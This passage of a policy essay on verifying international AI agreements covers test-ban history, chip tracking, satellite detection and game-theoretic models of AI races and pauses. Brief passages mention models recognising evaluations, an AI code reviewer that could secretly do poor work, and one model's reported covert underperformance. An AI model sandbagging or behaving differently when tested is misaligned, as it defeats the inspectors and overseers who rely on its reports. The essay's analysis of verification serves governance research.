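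By 1962, according to Time, US instruments had clearly detected a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away. This gave some support to a plan favoured by President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to give up control posts on Soviet soil and rely on distant instruments and inspections of suspicious events. But the two sides never agreed on the number of inspections.

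In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Richards and Zavales, in their history of test-ban monitoring, report a general belief at the time that seismology was inadequate for monitoring an underground ban. The three countries continued testing underground for decades.

So the tools largely determined what the treaty covered, but they don't explain why there was a treaty at all. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public alarm about fallout had given the governments strong reasons to sign something, and they signed the part they could check without inspectors. Political will also brought funding for better tools. The State Department asked for a study of how to improve seismic detection, and the US government then funded seismology on a large scale, including a worldwide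 network of standard seismographs.

Later agreements went further as monitoring improved. A US-Soviet treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned all of them. The monitoring network built for the 1996 treaty detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was probably smaller than a kiloton. Much better instruments had made a full ban checkable, but not enough governments wanted one. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has still not come into force.

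An article in War on the Rocks recommends the episode to anyone designing limits on AI. It suggests that if governments ban only what they can easily check, such as very large training runs, developers may put more effort into what is still allowed, such as finding better algorithms.

### Satellites and missile treaties

Arms control came to rely on spy satellites, which had been built for other purposes. In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range missiles and bombers at existing levels, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 they signed the SALT I agreements, which limited long-range missiles and missile defences without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the change to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos from above.

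The agreement may also have become possible because the Soviet Union had largely caught up in numbers by 1972, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have left it well behind. Comparing two negotiations can't show which change mattered more. Satellites were probably necessary, since neither government would accept foreign inspectors and there was no other good way to count. But satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so having them did not immediately produce an agreement.

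Uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control possible between rivals, according to the New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*. If that is right, it is best to develop verification tools before anyone knows whether governments will want them, because the opportunity for an agreement may not last as long as the research takes.

Before satellites, countries used spies and newspapers to keep track of each other's warships. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships because these took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. They failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but like an aircraft factory it can serve more than one purpose, since the same chips can run a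 chatbot for customers or train its successor.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement by controlling specialised chips. It divides enforcement into tracking new chips, finding existing ones that are hidden, and making sure that nobody uses supervised chips to break the rules. The proposals concentrate on supervision; seven of the eight, for example, would use on-site inspectors.

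New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to an approved data centre, which would reveal any that went missing. If a factory refused to cooperate, the parties could halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, though they didn't study whether companies and governments would accept it.

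Tracking new chips doesn't help with those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total. That figure is an upper limit on what a secret project could have, since most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses.

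Under an agreement, countries would first declare their data centres, which inspectors would then visit. Declarations alone aren't enough. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' reports don't replace outside oversight. Somebody also has to look for undeclared data centres. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups ten ways of detecting violations by the access they require. Governments can use satellites without the suspected country's permission, as they did for SALT I. Other methods require that country to let people in, or depend on special rules for the hardware.

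Satellite images reliably reveal facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, an AI chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Their cooling equipment looks out of place on buildings of their size, but the smaller a facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study didn't look for deliberately hidden data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

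Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on the limit inspectors must enforce. An H100 can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. Ten thousand of them would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement in about three days, and one thousand would pass it in a month. Two of the other proposals set their strict limits at 10²⁷, which would take ten thousand chips about eight years. Satellites could therefore help a lot in enforcing the looser limit, but they would probably miss a building large enough to break the tighter one.

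The looser limit won't stay adequate, however. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same dangerous capability, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. Chip tracking and supervision would become more expensive but would not break down in the same way, since inspectors would already know about the chips involved.

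### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors in a declared data centre would need to tell permitted work, such as running existing models for customers, from a forbidden training run. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or use security features in the chips themselves. They could also ask the developer for a record of a training run and repeat parts of it to check whether the results match. This would reveal a false declaration, but only for chips that the inspectors know about. Some older chips lack the security features, and separate measuring devices may not work for all of these chips.

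*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible approaches into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Natural examples would be on-site inspectors, cryptographic proof of a training run and monitoring built into data centres. The Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published the paper on 24 November 2026. Its authors include researchers from both sides, who agree that the three approaches complement one another and that the methods vary in maturity. They want governance goals turned into concrete claims that the parties can check, and they want the research done in a way that both countries trust. Without that trust, a monitoring device designed only by Americans might be useless in a Chinese data centre, even if it worked perfectly.

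The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements would work with existing hardware, while others would need large investments first. A few years could be too slow on the AI Futures Project's timeline. The Institute for Progress wants countries with national AI institutes to start building the technical capacity together now. As with seismology, some governments would have to pay for the tools before they knew whether there would be a treaty.

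If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, its operator can turn it off and they can check that it stays off. This method already works, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it as the last resort, which is why they consider supervising known chips a solvable problem. But switching off data centres would be extremely expensive, and few governments would agree to do it for long. Better verification tools would let people keep using AI while the agreement lasted, which would make restraint less expensive and therefore more likely, even though the tools aren't strictly necessary to detect cheating at declared sites.

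Detecting a violation also has to lead to a response. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the cheater stops cheating because the other state would end the deal. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what the parties would do about a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A country that discovered a hidden data centre might hesitate to end an agreement it still wanted.

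### Checking limits on research

Algorithms are much harder to police than chips. Peter Barnett of MIRI studied the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models, and found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size in the world. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports Barnett's finding but also lists 28 ways to make a ban on research more credible.

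Several verification tools depend on people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough for governments to interview and watch many of them. A whistleblower could reveal a secret project that leaves no trace on a satellite image. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments could set up such schemes quickly, but the schemes would miss a small, loyal team.

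A criminal ban would also discourage people from trying. Scher guesses that frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but admits the figure is speculative. Even a weak check could help if most researchers obey the law anyway. However, the research that continued would include state projects, which would worry a rival most.

For companies that declare themselves, Scher puts most hope in automated checks. An AI could review code for forbidden research and report only violations, so foreign inspectors wouldn't have to read the code. Inspectors could also check every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A researcher might secretly discover a new algorithm on a handful of chips, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. Testing and using the algorithm would usually take a large data centre, which inspectors would be watching. These checks wouldn't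 catch someone who also had a large secret data centre.

These automated checks are less ready than whistleblower schemes or interviews. Inspectors would need proof that the right review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI. International search warrants are also less useful than they seem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

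AI that can do research would weaken many of these checks. A secret project has to recruit and house human researchers, who can talk to the authorities, but a government with capable research AIs and a hidden data centre would need far fewer people. Monitoring an AI raises fewer legal objections than monitoring a person, but that only helps with AIs that inspectors can find. Secret AI research is a serious problem for Plan A because the AIs that would make the extra time productive would also make it easier to cheat. MIRI's plan avoids some of this danger by stopping earlier.

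### When inspection gives away secrets

Closer inspection can make an agreement harder to reach. Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because inspection can reveal more than whether a country is cheating. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the checks that would satisfy one country make the other too vulnerable, no level of inspection works for both.

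Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Convincing the United States that Iraq had given up its banned weapons would have required inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspections, and senior American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not put Saddam at risk, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is a lot to attribute to one cause, but the case shows that a country may resist inspections even when it is complying.

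The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed both a less intrusive way to verify compliance and a change of mind among Soviet leaders. The missiles were on mobile launchers, so satellites couldn't keep count of them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

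An inspector who could read an AI company's training code might copy its best algorithms, and one with access to the model itself might steal it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep everything else private, including customer data. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. A company might use them to prove that a training run stayed below the limit.

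Such a proof covers only the computation that the company chose to submit. Inspectors would still need to know the number and location of the chips, and an attacker could use a complete list of data centres to choose targets. Plan A accepts this risk because its threat of mutual destruction requires each country to know where the other's data centres are. But a government that feared a surprise attack might refuse to hand over the list.

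Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could collect the sensitive information and report only whether each side was complying. But the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq gives governments good reason to doubt that any monitor would stay neutral. Better satellites would avoid this problem, at least for facilities large enough to find from above.

### When openness speeds up a race

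Inspection can also tell rivals how close they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what this does to the risks they take. In their model, each of two states has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance k is x − s. The chance that state i beats state j is

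P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

The winner uses the technology, and a disaster that hurts both states follows with probability 1 − s. The parameter m measures how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. If m is 0, both states have an equal chance of winning whatever their performance, so neither has any reason to cut corners on safety. If m is very large, the state with the better performance almost always wins.

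Suppose the states know each other's capabilities and m is extremely large. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity ranges from just above 0 to 1 and measures how much a state minds its rival winning safely. If enmity is 0.9, a state that leads by 0.9 chooses full safety, but one that leads by only 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Openness therefore makes the race safer when it reveals a wide gap, and much more dangerous when the gap is narrow.

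A state that knows only its own capability can't adjust the risks it takes to the gap between it and its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities is safer on average than secrecy, unless the race is very decisive. In their main illustration, secrecy becomes safer when m, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning. Nobody knows what m is for frontier AI, but it could be high if a small lead let one country automate its research and extend that lead.

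Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the model to several historical races. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The launch showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. In the missile race, because of secrecy, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. It learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40.

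The missile case fits the model imperfectly. The United States learned that it was well ahead but still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so accurate information didn't stop that race. The cases illustrate the model without testing it.

These results suggest that tools that check compliance without measuring capability are better suited to an AI agreement. A country could prove that it trained nothing above the limit without revealing how good its best model is, whereas a detailed comparison of the two countries' strongest models would reveal this. Timing also matters, because countries might have to declare their chips before the limits take effect. If the talks then failed, each would know how close the other was. A narrow gap is less dangerous once limits are in force and the checks work, because neither side can easily race ahead.

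### Which of this work also helps alignment?

The test ban and SALT I support Dafoe's view that tools for checking compliance can help coordination, but most of these tools have little to do with alignment. A complete record of the world's chips would make a pause easier to enforce, but it would not help researchers tell whether a model is honest. Verification tools can therefore complement treaties even if alignment work does not.

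| Technical work | Use in an agreement | Use in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and finding data centres | Reveals undeclared computing power | None directly |
| Measuring power use and network traffic | Helps to reveal forbidden training runs | Very little |
| Proving what data a model learned from | Reveals banned training methods or data | Helps auditors look for data that taught the model bad behaviour |
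| Evaluating models | Reveals unexplained gains in capability | Finds dangerous abilities and dishonest behaviour |
| Making AI reviewers reliable | Lets inspectors check code without reading it | Lets people supervise more AI work than they could check themselves |

Evaluations are the clearest overlap between verification and alignment research. If a country has agreed not to improve its models and a new one is suddenly much better, inspectors have a reason to investigate. But Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that researchers can't yet reliably estimate the upper limit of what a model can do. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty when they try to find out whether a model would behave well outside a test, so progress on it would help them as well as inspectors.

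Evidence about training could be useful in the same way. A government might want to know whether its rival had trained a model to hide its abilities or carry out cyberattacks, and a company might want to know whether its own model had learned such behaviour by accident. Early methods exist for proving which data a model was trained on, but Scher doesn't consider them ready for inspectors to use.

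Automated code review depends on alignment more directly. An AI reviewer that secretly did poor work could hide a violation from everyone, and GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance makes this a practical concern. If the parties relied on AI to enforce the rules, each would need evidence that the AI was reliable and that the other side hadn't tampered with it.

Alignment research can also make verification harder when it makes models more capable. If researchers published a training method that increased capabilities, a hidden data centre of a given size would become more dangerous. The parties would then have to lower their limits towards the point where inspectors can no longer find violators.

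Alignment research might contribute most by giving governments something better to verify than the amount of computation used in training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case before a developer could go ahead. They focus on limits on training computation instead, because AI safety is too poorly understood to say much about how such approval would work. With a better understanding, governments could allow a large training run that was demonstrably safe and forbid a small one that wasn't. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden data centres, since a developer working in secret wouldn't submit a safety case.

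## Does faster safety research make rivals more willing to slow down?

If alignment progress makes the race less dangerous, an agreement needs stronger checks. But alignment research could also raise the speed at which developers can go without extra risk, so rivals would give up less by keeping to a safe speed. Two economic models from late 2026 show how these effects can work against each other. All the numbers in this section are illustrative, including those calculated below from the models' formulas, because nobody has measured how fast safety research advances or what a government would pay for a lead.

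### Staying below a rising limit

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government making them. They think the answer might also apply to the United States and China.

In the model, each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to full, and can change speed at any time. Safety research steadily raises a threshold, the level of capability that people can handle safely. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster could happen that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, so each wants to get ahead.

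The firms are racing if both always go at full speed. They are pacing if they rise together with the threshold and never go above it. If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it holds back while the other catches up.

Let full speed be 1 and let the threshold rise at speed g, between 0 and 1. A firm with capability A₁, whose rival has capability A₂, earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂). The parameter α measures how much the firm's own progress raises its profit, and β, which is smaller, measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Suppose for now that it is zero up to the threshold and a constant λ above it.

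If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore costs each firm (1−g)(α−β) in growth and spares it the hazard λ. It is worth it for both if

λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

Below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its behaviour alone, and permanent pacing is not.

A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1−g)α, because the rival gains on it. If the hazard exceeds (1−g)α, the leader still does better to slow down and avoid the danger for a while, so pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt, and each firm will pace only if it expects the other to.

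Now let α = 2 and β = 1, and let the firms discount future profits at rate r = 3. These are strong incentives, because in one unit of time a firm at full speed would multiply its profit about sevenfold if its rival stood still, and a profit one unit of time away is worth only 5% as much as the same profit today. For firms starting at the threshold, racing is worth 1/(r − (α−β) + λ) to each firm and pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α−β)).

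| Hazard λ | Safety speed g | Cutoffs | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.408 | 0.400 | Pacing fails |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.408 | 0.455 | Pacing is an equilibrium, universal racing is not |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.435 | 0.455 | Both are equilibria |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.465 | 0.455 | Pacing fails |

Speeding up safety research from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the firms willing to pace at a hazard of 0.45. If researchers then make going above the threshold only a third as dangerous, the firms go back to racing. The threat of retaliation can't prevent this, because each firm now prefers a permanent race to permanent pacing.

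The result is worse for everyone else. Firms that pace face no risk of disaster, while firms that race at a hazard of 0.15 have a 78% chance of one within ten units of time and are certain to have one eventually. The firms still consider themselves slightly better off, because they lose only their profits in a disaster and care little about disasters far in the future. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms considered the harm to society. A government might, which is one reason to expect more restraint from countries than from companies.

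So faster safety research supports restraint, but research that only makes overshooting less dangerous weakens it. A reliable method for aligning the next generation of models would raise g, while better ways to contain a misaligned model or recover from its attacks might mostly lower λ. Much alignment work would do some of both. The quantity 1−g is like an alignment tax, and in this example pacing becomes possible once it falls far enough.

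### When the danger grows gradually

With a constant hazard, both cutoffs shrink to zero as g approaches 1. Fast enough safety research will then end the race, however small the hazard. But this result depends on the danger starting abruptly at the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that starts at zero and grows in proportion to how far the leading firm is above the threshold. Faster safety research still favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium however fast that research is. With the same values of α, β and r, universal racing is an equilibrium at every g below 1 if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance. If it rises by less than 2, permanent pacing is never an equilibrium. When safety research is almost as fast as development, the racers move away from the threshold very slowly, so they gain little speed by racing but also run little risk for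 a long time.

A government that expects the first steps beyond the safe level to be nearly harmless may keep racing even if alignment research is going very well. Someone who expects a sudden loss of control should be more optimistic that fast alignment research can help cooperation.

Whether firms will pause also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. In this model a pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety research catches up. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.45 and g = 0.8, two tied firms will wait for safety only if they are less than about 0.08 units above the threshold. Beyond that, they would rather race forever. At g = 0.7, the limit is only about 0.04 units. So safety research may do more to encourage restraint if it comes early, before the wait becomes too long for either firm to accept.

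### Progress that a rival can't see

AI companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that stops pacing can race in secret for the whole delay and gain a lead.

The longest delay at which pacing is sustainable depends on the hazard and the speed of safety research, g. With the same α, β and r and a hazard of 0.3, that delay is about 0.10 units of time if g is 0.75 and about 0.31 if g is 0.8. If g is 0.8 but the hazard falls to 0.22, it is only about 0.05. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable at any delay. Faster safety research thus lets rivals tolerate more secrecy, but they need more openness when overshooting is less dangerous.

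Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an independent AI evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators would do much the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness can be dangerous when rivals are nearly even, but in their model the rivals choose their level of safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals keep watching each other, and each knows that the other will respond.

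If the United States were clearly ahead, it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept the pacing equilibrium, because the leader has to let its rival catch up. At a hazard of 0.3 and a safety speed of 0.8, a leader more than about 0.06 units ahead would do better to race forever than to hold to the threshold while its rival caught up. A treaty that froze both countries at their current positions would spare the leader this loss but would create other problems.

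### Why a pause may run out of time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a freeze. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while their safety research continues. Their data centres keep growing, with computing power doubling every six months. Many of the other inputs, including the 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

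Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard from each country's AI:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S).

F is capability and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system that capable, and k(F)·Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. During a pause Ḟ is zero, so only the danger from existing systems remains. In the calibration, a year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at any given capability and speed by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. This reduction lasts after the pause ends.

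In this model, safety research provides most of the value of a pause. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A joint pause with safety research cuts it to 27% if the pause lasts 12 months, and to 7% if it lasts 24. When the leader pauses alone for 12 months, the risk falls to 29% if it moves its research chips to safety, but only to 71% if it gives all its chips to customers.

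These probabilities assume that the first country to reach the model's highest capability level ends the danger from both countries, for example by defending the world against the other's AI. This assumption about what happens after the race makes a very large difference. If each country has to get through the dangerous period separately, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

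The agreement also has to last until the pause ends. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly broke the agreement would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. After 12 months of pause, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months only 5.7, because it would have far more chips. The leader would then have much less time to respond, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

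A deadline for inspectors to detect violations can therefore become too weak during the pause. If they took ten months to detect a breakout that began at the start of the pause, the leader could still respond in time, but the same delay would be too long for a breakout that began in month 12.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would be willing to pay for. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country gets 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both race.

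Relative to racing, complying is worth 1.5 more and a successful breakout is worth 2.2 more. A breakout is therefore worse than complying if its chance of success is below 1.5/2.2, or 68%, so inspectors can deter it if they have more than a 32% chance of catching it in time. If they make an average of m discoveries per month, their chance of catching a breakout within w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

Monitoring at a rate of m discoveries a month costs each country 27 × m. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the highest rate they will fund is about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months, the critical response window, to have a 32% chance of catching a breakout. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window at month 18.9, and from then on the countries can't sustain the agreement voluntarily. At month 24, adequate monitoring is still possible, but it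 would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that attempted a breakout anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Even at the start, a government that wanted to hold that chance to 10% would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Governments that fear an irrational or overconfident rival might well want that much.

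The length of the agreement depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. It also depends on how long the leader takes to restart its programme after inspectors discover a breakout.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never possible | Never possible | Never possible |

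At the baseline cost, the first month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Halving the cost lengthens it by almost 13 months if the leader can restart at once. The game stops applying at month 31.8 because the pause would then end on schedule before a breakout could succeed, not because monitoring fails. A verification tool can therefore extend an agreement if its cost is low, but a high cost may prevent the agreement from starting.

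### Safety research as part of the deal

The follower in this model normally learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. Gan considers an agreement that requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and has inspectors check that it does. Over a 36-month joint pause, this requirement lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%.

In the monitoring game, governments assume a 10% risk under cooperation. Cutting that risk by the same proportion, to 6.8%, raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out becomes less tempting, and each country is willing to pay for more monitoring. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Inspecting the safety work adds to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer if the increase is less than 27%.

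The gain depends on the extra safety research stopping if the agreement breaks down, so that only cooperation becomes safer and a race or a breakout stays as dangerous as before. Gan doesn't work out what would happen if safety research cut the risk by 32% in every case, but the same formulas apply. Racing would then be worth 1.38 instead of 1.0, and a successful breakout 3.52 instead of 3.2. The critical window would grow to about 12.6 months, which is more than the countries have even on the first day, so they couldn't sustain an agreement at all.

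Fudenberg and Koh found this pattern for firms. Safety progress supports restraint when rivals benefit from it mainly if they hold back, and undermines restraint when they benefit just as much if they race. But a country that learned how to align its models during a pause would still know how after the pause collapsed, so the real effect of matched research is probably somewhere between the two calculations.

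### A race too deadly to threaten

The agreement also relies on a threat. The follower has to believe that if it breaks out, the leader will restart its own programme, even though restarting would make the world more dangerous for both of them.

In the main example, the leader would restart. Doing so recovers a half share of strategic control, which is worth 2 if the leader survives. The race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.8, of which 0.6 is development costs and 0.2 is the added risk to everything else the country values.

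But 40% is lower than the scenario's estimate of 80% for a race from the start of the pause. At an 80% risk, the expected gain from restarting is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the development costs alone, so the leader would rather let the follower go ahead. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it.

Safety research gradually makes the threat credible again by making a race more survivable. At the scenario's own risk levels, this takes 6.1 months of safety research during the pause. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the countries can then sustain cooperation only until month 10.4, and they would have to get through the first six months without a credible threat. Under Plan A, the countries' ability to destroy each other's data centres is meant to supply a different threat, although Forethought doubts that governments would use it.

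Suppose racing is much safer to begin with, with a 25% risk if the leader races alone at full speed and 28% if both countries race. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but cooperation prevents much less harm, so the countries will pay for much less monitoring. The agreement is sustainable only until month 0.1 at the baseline cost, and until month 5.3 at half that cost.

So alignment progress can first help an agreement and then hurt it. While a race would be almost suicidal, progress makes it possible to punish a cheater. Once punishment is possible, further progress that makes racing safer gives rivals less reason to have an agreement.

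### What the clock depends on

The window shrinks because computing power grows during the pause. If it doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If the countries stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would no longer fall. Forethought's proposal to start with a ban on new chips would therefore keep the window from shrinking, as well as make a collapse less explosive. In Gan's model the ban would do little harm to safety, because safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the total. In practice, having fewer chips would probably hinder alignment research.

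The follower's relative weakness also gives the leader more time to react to a secret advance. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline cost the agreement could never start. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader finds it easier to wait for a rival that is close behind. The results differ because the two agreements protect different things. A leader with a close rival has less of a lead to give up by waiting, but also less time to react if the rival secretly advances.

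The weakest part of the argument may be Gan's assumption that a country gains a decisive advantage once it passes the other's frozen level. In the same model, the leader still reaches the highest level of capability first, at month 39.6, even if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for cyberattacks or military pressure. If only the final winner gained, this follower would have little reason to cheat, and the dates above would be too pessimistic.

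The payoffs are also assumed, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The general results are more useful than the dates. A growing stock of chips leaves less time to respond, though cheaper monitoring can make up for some of the lost time.

### More players, and safety as a choice

Both models have two players. A real agreement would also have to deal with several companies in each country, and eventually with other countries.

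Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each additional company makes the others race harder, provided that adding companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given level of research. Each company gets the full benefit of going faster but counts only its own share of the danger. One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow down only partway. With three companies, a race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Forcing each company to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% cuts the risk to 54%, while a common rule on speed cuts it to 4%.

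In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Under Gan's model, the accord could make a race somewhat safer without slowing it.

Restraint may still be possible with more players, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops can't start again. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, the limit on how far a race can go holds for any number of firms. The last firm still racing would prefer to stop at that limit, the second-to-last firm knows this, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm. The argument fails if the firms can't see each other clearly, which is more likely when there are many.

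In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody chooses how fast the threshold rises either, whereas real developers decide how much to spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and shows that a more fragmented industry puts a larger share of them into speed.

If competition takes resources away from safety research, g is lower in a race, and pacing becomes harder to sustain just when it is most needed. But an agreement that moved researchers and chips into safety would raise g and become easier to keep. This feedback would make alignment and coordination stronger complements than they are in either two-player model, but only if the freed resources went to safety.

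### When rivals disagree about the danger

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. No government knows either of these things about frontier AI. Alignment research could help by locating the threshold, but two countries might read the same evidence differently.

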